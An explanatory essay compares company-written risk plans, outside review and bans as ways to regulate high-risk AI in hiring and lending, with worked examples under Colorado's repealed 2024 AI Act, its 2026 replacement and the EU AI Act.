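# Company-written risk plans, outside review or bans: what works for high-risk AI

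## The three options and how to judge them

High-risk AI is AI whose errors or misuse can seriously harm people's safety, rights or life chances. Software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or matches faces in shops can qualify, although the list differs from law to law. Governments have three options for limiting the harm. Under self-defined mitigation, they let the company choose its safeguards, document them and judge whether they suffice. Under external review, they require a body outside the company to assess the system or its safeguards. Under prohibition, they forbid the use, for everyone or for one company, permanently or temporarily.

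A hiring tool might read CVs, score each applicant and pass the highest scorers to a recruiter. A software firm (the developer) builds the tool, and an employer (the deployer) uses it. Such tools can go wrong in ways nobody intended. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after it disproportionately recommended men. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) traces this bias to historical training data in which male applicants heavily outnumbered women.

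Under a duty of self-defined mitigation, the developer would write down how the tool might disadvantage people, test for it, choose remedies and follow its own plan. The employer would do the same for its use of the tool, for instance by deciding when a recruiter should overrule a score. Neither plan would need outside approval. External review would require both companies to give an auditor, certifier or regulator access to their data or the tool itself, and a strict version would keep the tool off the market until it passed. Under a prohibition, the developer could not sell the tool, and the employer would go back to reading CVs or find another method.

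Few laws use only one of the three options. A statute might let the company write the plan, require it to hire an auditor and publish a summary of the audit, and leave any order to stop to a court. Calling this "external review" would be accurate but not very informative, because the auditor cannot stop anything. It is more useful to ask who sets the standard, who tests the system, who sees the results and who can halt its use. Amazon held all four powers in its own experiment. As far as anyone can tell, it used them well, but if it had kept the algorithm, a rejected applicant would have had little chance of finding out the reason for the rejection.

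### Measuring discrimination in hiring

Any standard for the CV tool has to define discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal statute on job discrimination, supports two theories, which the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins separates by intent and effect. Disparate treatment means treating people less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent if the employer cannot justify the practice. A tool that deducted points for being a woman would be disparate treatment. One that rewarded unbroken employment, and so gave lower scores to women who had taken time off to raise children, would raise a question of disparate impact.

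The usual measure of impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring tool with these results would just pass, but if one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.39/0.5 = 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

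That sensitivity is one reason not to mistake 0.8 for the legal test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio does not reflect sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, though the groups differ by a single decision. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the threshold, though chance could hardly produce a gap of 900 people. The ratio also does not reflect justification or motive. An employer may be able to defend a ratio of 0.7 by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, while a ratio of 0.95 is no defence for an employer who set out to disfavour women.

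The rule's official standing is also in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under these guidelines, an employer whose procedure shows adverse impact must carry out a formal study to prove that the procedure is job-related, according to a June 2026 analysis on the legal news site Mondaq. That same month, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, told the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the benchmark that employers and auditors know best. It would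 not end liability for disparate impact, however, because that liability does not depend on the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

### The case for company plans, and its limits

Companies know their own products and can inspect them more closely than a government can. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Twice a year, headquarters sent inspectors, usually three, who arrived unannounced and stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice. One quality manager also tested the laboratory staff by secretly slipping understrength samples into their work, which a government inspector had no legal authority to do. A developer that tests its own CV tool has a similar advantage, since it can retrain the model, change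 one input at a time and see how the scores change.

The theory of management-based regulation builds on this advantage. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages at which a law can intervene in a company's work: planning, acting and output. A technology-based rule applies to acting and would tell the developer which method to use. A performance-based rule applies to output and might set a maximum gap between men's and women's selection rates. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires the company to identify hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures, but lets the company decide what the plan contains. American meat plants work under such a system. Each plant identifies the points in production where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, sets a limit for each point and records whether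 it stays within the limits. The Department of Agriculture does not approve the plans in advance, but it can review them, read the records and take its own samples.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where the government cannot easily measure the outcome and where companies differ widely or technology changes fast. Coglianese and Crum think AI fits this description because its uses are so varied and its models change so quickly that no regulator could write fixed rules for all of them. The argument is strong for general-purpose systems but weaker for the CV tool, because selection rates can be counted if someone records applicants' sex and race. Coglianese and Crum also accept that tools with narrow, well-defined tasks could face performance tests.

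Braithwaite's own proposal, enforced self-regulation, gives the state a larger role. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The company also sets up an internal compliance group. If managers overrule that group, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's own rules becomes an offence. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) later placed the model midway between voluntary self-regulation and detailed government command, and combined it with an "enforcement pyramid", in which regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to harsher measures against companies that do not respond. Both theories of company-written plans assume a capable authority in the background, so neither supports leaving companies alone.

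The usual weakness of company-written plans is that companies may lack the motive to enforce them. Braithwaite writes that companies may be more capable than governments of policing corporate conduct, but "they are not necessarily more willing". He concedes that some would slip provisions that suit them past the agency, and that no arrangement can make compliance staff fully independent of the managers who control their budgets and offices.

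Even when a company acts in good faith, its safeguards nearly always leave some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this is a value judgement on which regulators and affected people should have a say. They give an example from medical devices of what happens otherwise. The European Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible regardless of cost, and at least one consultancy simply advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

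### The case for outside review and for bans

Outside review is the obvious way to correct for a company's self-interest. An auditor who finds that the CV tool disadvantages women does not lose the sale, and an official who reads the audit has no product to launch. Outside reviewers can also help a small agency oversee more than its own staff could, which is why Coglianese and Lazer treat private certifiers as a possible supplement to scarce public inspectors.

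But reviewers usually depend on the company for data and often for their fee. Researchers have measured this incentive in pollution audits. Gerchick and colleagues, who found serious gaps in the bias audits that employers published under New York City's hiring law, list several concerns from earlier research. Companies may gain undue influence over their auditors. Auditors may choose whichever data or model gives the best figures. A published audit may make a tool look respectable even though the auditors barely examined it. Even an honest audit of one tool can miss discrimination by recruiters or other software elsewhere in the hiring process. Reviewers need expertise as well as independence. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report in which the US government's own auditors said that federal inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the plants' plans.

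Bans avoid much of this argument over plans and audits. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) groups bans with licensing as precautionary measures, based on the principle of avoiding unproven technologies. Bans make most sense where no safeguard would reduce the residual risk enough, or where bargaining over the limit is itself the danger. Braithwaite strongly supported company-written rules, but he wanted a non-negotiable national limit on coal dust in mines and the closure of any mine that could not meet it.

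The simplicity of a ban also has drawbacks. Coglianese and Crum observe that banning race as a variable would not stop an AI model from discriminating, because the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. Such a ban could make discrimination worse if it kept developers from using data on race to check for it. Banning the whole CV tool would stop its errors along with any benefits. The employer would still have to choose among applicants, and human recruiters discriminate too, so whether the ban helps depends on what replaces the tool.

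### Deterrence

All three options need companies to obey when obedience is costly. The standard economic account, which Braithwaite takes from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, compares two amounts. One is the cost of complying. The other is the expected cost of not complying, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty if detected:

*A company that cares only about money complies when: cost of complying < probability of detection × penalty.*

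Suppose that properly testing and repairing the CV tool would cost $300,000, the penalty for skipping this work is $1 million, and the authority catches one offender in ten. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, so the company saves money by ignoring the law. To make compliance less expensive than breaking the law, the authority must catch more than three offenders in ten or the penalty must rise above $3 million. A stricter standard would not help by itself, because it raises the cost of complying while leaving the expected penalty roughly the same. The companies that still comply perform better, but more companies break the law. Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed that, beyond some point, tightening the standard can make overall results worse.

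Coglianese and Lazer apply the same reasoning to company plans. A company decides whether to plan seriously and then whether to carry out the plan. Planning has a cost. Carrying out the plan may bring the company a gain or a loss, but it can learn which only by planning, so it has to rely on an expected value when it decides whether to plan.

| Does the expected gain cover the cost of planning? | Does carrying out the plan then pay? | What the authority must enforce |
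|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer consider the bottom row the most common case, and discrimination by the CV tool probably belongs there. It harms rejected applicants, who are not the developer's customers, and fixing it may cost money without increasing sales.

Making companies fix the problems they find, without penalizing them for failing to look, can discourage them from looking. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it, and a 10% chance that it will reveal a problem the regulator will make it fix for $2 million. The expected result is $100,000 − $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before the cost of the study, so the company prefers not to look. A developer that must repair any bias it finds, but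 faces no penalty for failing to test, has the same incentive not to test.

The probability of detection depends largely on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, access, powers and budget an authority has to find and punish breaches. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, notes that many studies find companies changing their behaviour in anticipation of regulation, even before enforcement begins. This effect presumably fades if enforcement never comes.

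### Four tests of adequacy

These arguments suggest four tests for any arrangement, whichever of the three options it uses. The first is whether the company must meet a standard it did not set alone. The standard need not be a number, and it may come from a statute, a court, or a regulator that can reject a weak plan. But if the developer of the CV tool decides both how large a gap between men and women is tolerable and whether the tool stays within that limit, a breach is almost impossible to define.

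Others must also be able to check the evidence. For the CV tool, that means counts of applicants and selections for each group, with missing data declared, not just a statement that the tool is fair. Coglianese and Lazer suggest ways to encourage honest evidence, including penalties for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of at least part of the data.

Someone has to detect failures once the tool is in use. Individual complaints are a poor way to do this because an applicant sees only one rejection, not the pattern across thousands. Detection therefore usually requires routine monitoring or an authority that actively looks for failures.

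Finally, somebody must be able and willing to stop the tool. That person can work inside the company. In some American drug companies that Braithwaite studied, the quality control director made a written decision on every batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* similarly recommends that AI regulators worry less about exhaustive reporting and more about building accountability into companies' decision-making authority. A company plan could therefore pass all four tests if it has an approved standard, open records and a safety officer whom the sales department cannot overrule. An outside audit that nobody has to act on fails the last test. A ban sets the standard in advance, but it too fails if no authority looks for companies that ignore it.

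## Colorado's 2024 AI Act: a duty to write and follow one's own plan

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to the National Law Review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, relied mainly on companies writing their own plans. It listed the documents that developers and deployers would have to produce but let them decide most of the content. Legislators repealed the Act two years later, before any of its duties had applied. Its text still shows in detail how a legislature can require companies to define and follow their own plans for reducing risk.

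### What companies had to do

The Act covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. These were decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, so a score that a human read before deciding could qualify.

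The act required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or other protected traits, so a disparity between two groups was not enough by itself. The definition excluded companies' testing of their own systems for bias and their use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

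Most of the planning fell to the deployer. It had to run a risk management programme that named the principles, processes and staff it used to identify, document and mitigate the risk of discrimination. It had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it at least once a year, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification. It also had to review each system separately every year to ensure that the system was not causing discrimination. The deployer could do the assessments and reviews itself or hire an outside firm.

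The developer had to give deployers the information they needed for this work, including summaries of the training data, the system's known limitations and a description of how the developer had tested for discrimination. If its own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the developer had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

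The Act exempted some companies from its heavier duties. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if it used the system as intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed the developer's assessment on to consumers. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their examiners already held them to equivalent rules that included regular audits. The Act mentioned audits only in this exemption, which allowed a bank to audit itself.

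### How following a framework became a defence

Two provisions gave a legal advantage, called a safe harbour, to companies that followed a stated procedure. Adopting a well-known framework was not enough on its own to qualify for either.

One was a presumption of reasonable care. It worked like this for a deployer:

1. The deployer wrote a risk management programme, which had to be "reasonable". Reasonableness depended partly on the company's size, its systems and its data. It also depended on the guidance in a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.
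2. The deployer carried out the Act's other duties, such as impact assessments and notices to consumers, along with any that the attorney general added by rule.
3. If the attorney general then sued, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care.
4. The attorney general could still win by producing evidence that it had not.

NIST's framework therefore helped with only the first step. A lender that followed it fully but never told applicants about its model would not have qualified for the presumption.

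The other provision gave a defence to companies that had already broken the Act. To use it, a company had to discover the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. It then had to fix the violation and show that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The wording here was stricter, because it named NIST's framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001 together, or another framework of equivalent strength. The difference may have been a drafting accident, but a company that followed only NIST's framework could not have been sure that the defence applied.

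Both advantages applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so they would not have helped a defendant sued by a rejected applicant under an older civil rights statute.

This left a company to choose the framework, the measure of discrimination, the size of gap that called for action and the remedy. The impact assessment had to list "any metrics" used to evaluate the system, but the Act did not require a comparison of results by race or sex. NIST's framework does not make up for this, since it is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk a company may tolerate. The attorney general could have written rules on the content of programmes and assessments but was not required to, and no official had to approve a plan before the company relied on it. In this respect the Act was weaker than Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which an agency can send a plan back.

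### A lender under the Act

Suppose a non-bank lender with 200 employees uses a model to approve or reject personal loans. In the first six months, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black residents of Colorado apply. The model approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

The lender's impact assessment had to describe the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, the steps taken against it, and the monitoring planned after launch. A careful lender might have promised to compare approval rates every three months, investigate any ratio below 0.8 and suspend the model if nobody could explain the gap. A less careful one might have written that race was not among the model's inputs and that staff would look into complaints, and only a lawsuit could have settled whether that plan was reasonable.

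Few people outside the company would have read either plan. The lender had to summarise on its website the kinds of AI it used and how it managed the risks. It also had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, the model's part in it, and the type and source of the data. Applicants could correct errors and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. They would not have learned from any of this that the model approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The attorney general could demand the full plan and assessment, and the lender would have had up to 90 days to hand them over. Journalists and researchers could not have obtained these documents from the state, because the Act exempted the documents from Colorado's open records law.

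The state might have learned of the problem late or never. Say the lender launched the model on 1 March and an analyst noticed the gap on 1 September. The lender's lawyers would have had to decide whether the gap was unlawful or reflected legitimate differences in credit risk. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement has made that judgement harder to predict. If they concluded on 1 November that the model discriminated unlawfully, the lender would have had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and by 30 January at the latest, eleven months after launch. The attorney general might have replied that the lender had discovered the discrimination in September. But if the lawyers had found the gap justified, or if no analyst had compared the rates, the lender would have had nothing to report.

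A lender that found and fixed the fault itself could have claimed the defence. If Black applicants had been approved at the same rate as white applicants, 180 more of them would have received loans. The Act did not define a cure, so it is unclear whether the lender would have had to reopen their cases or only fix the model for future applicants.

The Act dealt with part of the problem that Coglianese and Lazer identified, in which a company avoids looking for faults it would have to repair. A lender that skipped the yearly assessment violated the Act by that alone. But while the Act fixed how often a lender had to look for faults, its rules on how to look were much less detailed.

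Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, by suing under the state's consumer protection law. Consumers could not sue under the Act, and it gave no official the power to suspend a model without going to court.

### Objections from both sides

Business groups objected to the breadth of the risk management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Governor Jared Polis, who shared some of their doubts, signed the bill but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported.

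The complaint about cost is hard to assess because nobody had to comply. The law imposed many duties, but one programme could cover several systems, one assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and a company could reuse a similar assessment it had prepared under another law. The complaint about vagueness was stronger. Terms such as "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" gave companies freedom but left them unable to know beforehand whether their plans were good enough. Advance approval would have removed much of that uncertainty, but it would have meant more state control and more state staff.

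Civil rights groups wanted stronger testing and enforcement than the Act provided. It did not require companies to get independent tests or publish results by group. Companies could withhold trade secrets, though a deployer had to tell the consumer that it was doing so and why. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, even if the office lacked the staff or the will to do so.

Requiring companies to compare approval rates would have partly answered both complaints. They would have known what to measure, and the attorney general could have compared their figures. But the requirement would also have restricted the freedom that the Act was designed to leave companies.

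### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how to revise them and only postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the Act. It argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by compelling and restricting speech, burdened commerce between states, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection. In its complaint, xAI objected to making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, which was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, according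 to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might soon replace the Act. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case and protected companies from investigation and penalties over alleged violations occurring up to 14 days after a future ruling on an injunction. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer. Because the Act made him its only enforcer, his decision suspended it in practice before the legislature repealed it.

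Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, when no court had ruled on any of xAI's four claims. The bill had broad bipartisan support and followed two years of attempts to revise the original law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The bill keeps most of the 2024 act's duties concerning individual applicants, in a narrower form, but removes the duties to plan and to look for patterns.

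| Duty | 2024 Act (never applied) | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None, but other discrimination laws still apply |
| Planning | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the consumer where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, data used and its sources | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the technology's role, with details of the data on request |
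| Correction of data | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after the decision |
| Warning to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
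| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and cured it and followed a framework | Usually 60 days after official notice, until 2030 |

The new law is stricter than the 2024 Act in a few places. The 2024 Act left "human review" undefined. The new law requires a reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. Small companies also lose their exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law applies regardless of an organisation's size, unlike California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day.

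The safe harbour has also gone, and complying with the 2026 law is no defence to a discrimination claim under other statutes. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a contract clause that shifts liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party is generally void. In effect, Colorado has left discrimination to its older civil rights laws and given people some information to help them use those laws.

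In the lender example, that information would be of limited help. The lender would have to send explanations to all 580 rejected Black applicants, but it would not have to calculate the approval rates or mention them in the letters. Its records must show that it complied with the new law, and copies of the letters could show this.

A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each applicant separately, a lender that failed to send 1,000 explanations could owe up to $20 million. But if the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, he must first give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that breaks the law unknowingly and fixes the violation in time pays nothing, so the penalties mainly deter companies that break the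 law knowingly or repeatedly.

Legislators gave the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The department can also use its existing consumer protection staff, but the added funding and staff time are very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and public benefits across the state. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on cases brought and cure periods offered. This duty expires with the cure period on 1 January 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports.

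### The unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. There was no public sign of final rules by late November.

Much of the argument has been about when a system "materially influences" a decision, because a company has no duties under the new law if its system does not. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests. Under the first, an output falls outside the law only if its effect on the decision is trifling, trivial or incidental. The second also excludes an output if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose a loan officer sees a low score from the model, studies the applicant's bank statements and denies the loan. The lender would probably owe the applicant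 an explanation under the first test, but under the second it could argue that the bank statements mattered much more.

The October draft adopted the looser test. It also contains a presumption that the output influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this by showing that a competent person with authority to decide reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the looser test but objected to the presumption, arguing that agreement does not prove influence because a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons. That is true, but the company has access to the reviewer's reasoning and the applicant does not,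 so it makes sense to require the company to produce the evidence.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two consumer organisations argued that deployers could use several draft provisions to evade responsibility. The looser test seems open to this criticism, because a company makes the first judgement about whether the law covers its system, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to question that judgement. The statute no longer includes self-defined mitigation, but companies would still have considerable room to decide whether it covers their systems.

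The Colorado Department of Law also asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or admit that they had done no testing. Such a rule would restore some of the evidence that was lost along with the impact assessments, though it would go to deployers, not the public.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing complained about the short time left to comply. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind future enforcement decisions and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the xAI lawsuit could postpone the start date anyway. Under the April order,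 xAI has 28 days after the adoption of final rules to seek an injunction, and the order expressly includes rules under any replacement law.

### Why the plans did not survive

Letting companies write their own plans did not win the 2024 Act enough political support to survive. The Act set no numerical limit on discrimination and required no outside approval, yet opponents still attacked it as burdensome. It probably also suffered because its original start date was more than twenty months after the governor signed it. During that time, companies could foresee the work it would require, but the people it was meant to protect had not yet received any benefit they would miss. The federal government's opposition and the governor's doubts also counted against the Act, and one case is not enough to tell which of these pressures mattered most.

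Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists risk programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the old Act, and legislators dropped all three when they replaced it. They kept the rights to notice, correction and human review, which suggests that these were easier to defend. A rejected applicant can easily see the point of an explanation, whereas the benefit of an impact assessment is spread over many people who may never hear of it. Unfortunately, the assessments were the part of the Act most likely to uncover a pattern such as the lender's.

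Nobody can say whether the plans would have reduced discrimination, because no company had to follow one under the Act. Some companies may have prepared for it, but they had no duty to publish what they found. Even several years of operation might not have answered the question, because the assessments would have been confidential, companies would have chosen different measures, and the attorney general would have received notices only from companies that concluded their own systems discriminated. A small number of notices could have meant that discrimination was rare or that companies were not looking hard for it. The Act did not require anyone to collect the data a researcher would have needed to tell these apart: approval or selection rates by group, from before and after the start date, for similar companies inside and outside Colorado.

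## The EU AI Act: developers who certify their own high-risk systems

Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a company could have written its plan and kept it until the attorney general asked for it. The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) requires more before a high-risk system goes on sale. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must meet a list of legal requirements and complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets them. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring and credit, the developer does this assessment itself.

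The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet, so they have no enforcement record. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires a third party to assess the product. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit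 scoring among these uses.

A developer may still conclude that its system is exempt, although the use is on the list, because it poses no significant risk of harm. At least one of four conditions must apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
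- It only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it is high-risk. A program that only converts CVs to a common format could probably be exempt.

The European Commission had to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026 but issued only a draft, in May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would rule out some obvious ways to avoid the high-risk classification. A developer that markets a tool for recruitment could not avoid it by excluding recruitment in the terms of service. Adding a human reviewer would not be enough for an exemption either, and the Commission would assess a tool split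 into several modules as a whole if the modules together influence the decision. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are likely to follow them.

The developer alone decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Colorado's new law has no such register. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. The final Omnibus keeps the requirement, but the entry no longer includes a summary of the developer's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. A journalist could learn from the database that a developer claims its recruitment tool performs only a "preparatory task", but would have to ask the developer for its reasons.

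### What Articles 9 and 10 require

Article 9 requires the developer to manage risk throughout the system's life. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with what it learns after sale. It must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

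Before sale, the developer must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has already set. This makes it harder to run many tests and keep only the best result, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. The article also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does not make the developer responsible for a recruiter who ignores every woman the tool recommends.

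Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A developer that trained a CV tool on ten years of past hires would have to check whether men dominated those records, as they did in Amazon's abandoned experiment. Neither article sets a maximum gap between groups or specifies how to measure one.

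### Who assesses conformity

Article 43 assigns the assessment according to the type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses outside biometrics | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
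| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the developer applies them only in part | A notified body |
| Regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Under the self-assessment procedure, called internal control, the developer performs all three steps in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It then verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

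A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity as a third party. Under Annex VII, it reviews the developer's quality management and technical documentation. It can require more tests, run its own if the developer's are unsatisfactory, and refuse a certificate. After certification, it audits the developer periodically. The developer may choose any notified body, except for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority acts as the notified body.

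For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already requires. This does not guarantee an outside check, because some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

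### A CV tool on its way to the CE mark

The CE mark is the developer's statement that its product meets EU requirements. The table follows a CV-screening tool up to CE marking and lists the judgements that nobody outside the company has to review before the tool is sold.

| Step | What the developer produces | What only the developer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A description of the tool's intended purpose | Whether the tool is high-risk |
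| Risk file | A list of risks, safeguards and tests | Which risks are foreseeable and what counts as passing a test |
| Data checks | A record of data sources and possible biases | Whether the data are representative enough |
| Residual risk | A conclusion about the risks that remain | Whether they are acceptable |
| Documentation | A technical file and instructions for employers | Which results for particular groups employers need to see |
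| Internal control | The three checks in Annex VI | Whether the tool meets every requirement |
| Declaration and CE mark | A signed declaration of conformity | Whether the tool is ready for sale |

Suppose the developer tests the tool on past applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool advances 200 men and 150 women, an impact ratio of 150/200 = 0.75. After retraining, it advances 200 men and 172 women, which raises the ratio to 0.86, but its rate of agreement with experienced recruiters falls from 90% to 87%. The developer could stop here and record the remaining gap as acceptable, and a competitor could do the same at 0.75. Both could then sign the declaration and attach the mark.

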